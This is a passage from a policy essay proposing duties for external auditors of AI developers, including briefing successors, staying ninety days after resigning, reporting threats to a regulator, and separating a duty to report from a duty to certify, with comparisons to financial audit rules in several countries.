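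The American rules on handovers are a good model for the third duty. Before accepting a client, a new financial auditor must question its predecessor, including about management's honesty and the reasons for the change. The client has to give permission, and if it refuses, the new auditor should reconsider taking the job. For AI audits, the regulator should remove the need for permission, because a developer with few candidates might still find one willing to overlook a refusal. If the details are too dangerous to send, the old auditor could brief the new one at the developer's offices.

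A successor may not act on a briefing. The new auditor in Scheck's case disregarded its predecessor's warning about management. In its first report, the successor should therefore state what happened to each finding it inherited. If it thinks its predecessor was wrong about the filter, it should explain why, so that the regulator can compare the two accounts.

The duty to stay is the most burdensome of the four. It is meant to avoid a period in which nobody outside the company is watching a dangerous model. The ninety-day period is a judgement, but Super Micro's experience suggests that a company under pressure can find a new auditor in less than a month, which would leave about two months for the handover. The developer would have to keep paying the auditor and providing access. To prevent the developer from forcing the auditor out by withholding fees, the contract could require it to deposit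 three months' fees at the start, or $300,000 for an audit costing $1.2 million a year.

An auditor should resign at once if it loses its independence, for example because its parent company has just invested in the developer or its lead partner has accepted a job there. Staying would be worse than having no auditor for a time, because people might rely on its work. The auditor should report any threats from the developer to the regulator immediately, but threats should not release it from its duty to stay, because a developer could then get rid of its auditor by threatening it. The regulator should decide such cases within a few days and appoint a temporary auditor if necessary.

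These duties might lead small evaluators to refuse engagements that they could not leave quickly, which would be a serious problem in a field with so few of them. A 90-day limit is easier to accept than the Australian system, in which the regulator can withhold consent to a resignation. The fourth duty would probably be too much for evaluators that work without pay and by invitation. They could still put the first three into their contracts, together with a clause that preserves their right to warn officials after the contract ends.

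### Should anyone have to lend their name?

A firm that concludes its client is dishonest may strongly object to a duty to stay. The firm's reputation is its main asset, and as long as the firm stays, the developer can tell customers that it has an independent auditor. Professional ethics also forbid accountants to be associated with statements they believe are misleading. A firm might also have a moral objection that reporting could not resolve, for example if it believes that nobody should build the model.

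A duty to report differs from a duty to certify. Under the rules proposed here, a departing auditor would have to pass on what it already knows and keep watching for a limited time, but it would never have to sign an opinion. India's rules make much the same distinction, since an auditor that must finish its report before leaving can state in it that management withheld information. Lawyers and doctors also accept limits on when they may abandon a client, and nobody assumes they therefore approve of everything the client does.

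This answer does not fully solve the problem, because an auditor's presence can reassure people even when it has certified nothing. The public notice should therefore state that the auditor is leaving and currently gives no assurance about the developer's safeguards. The developer should be required to repeat this statement whenever it mentions the auditor. If it fails to do so, the auditor should no longer have a duty to stay.

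The duty should also fall on the firm, not on individuals. An employee who can no longer work on the project in good conscience should be free to leave it immediately, as long as the firm keeps their notes and someone else can explain them to the regulator.
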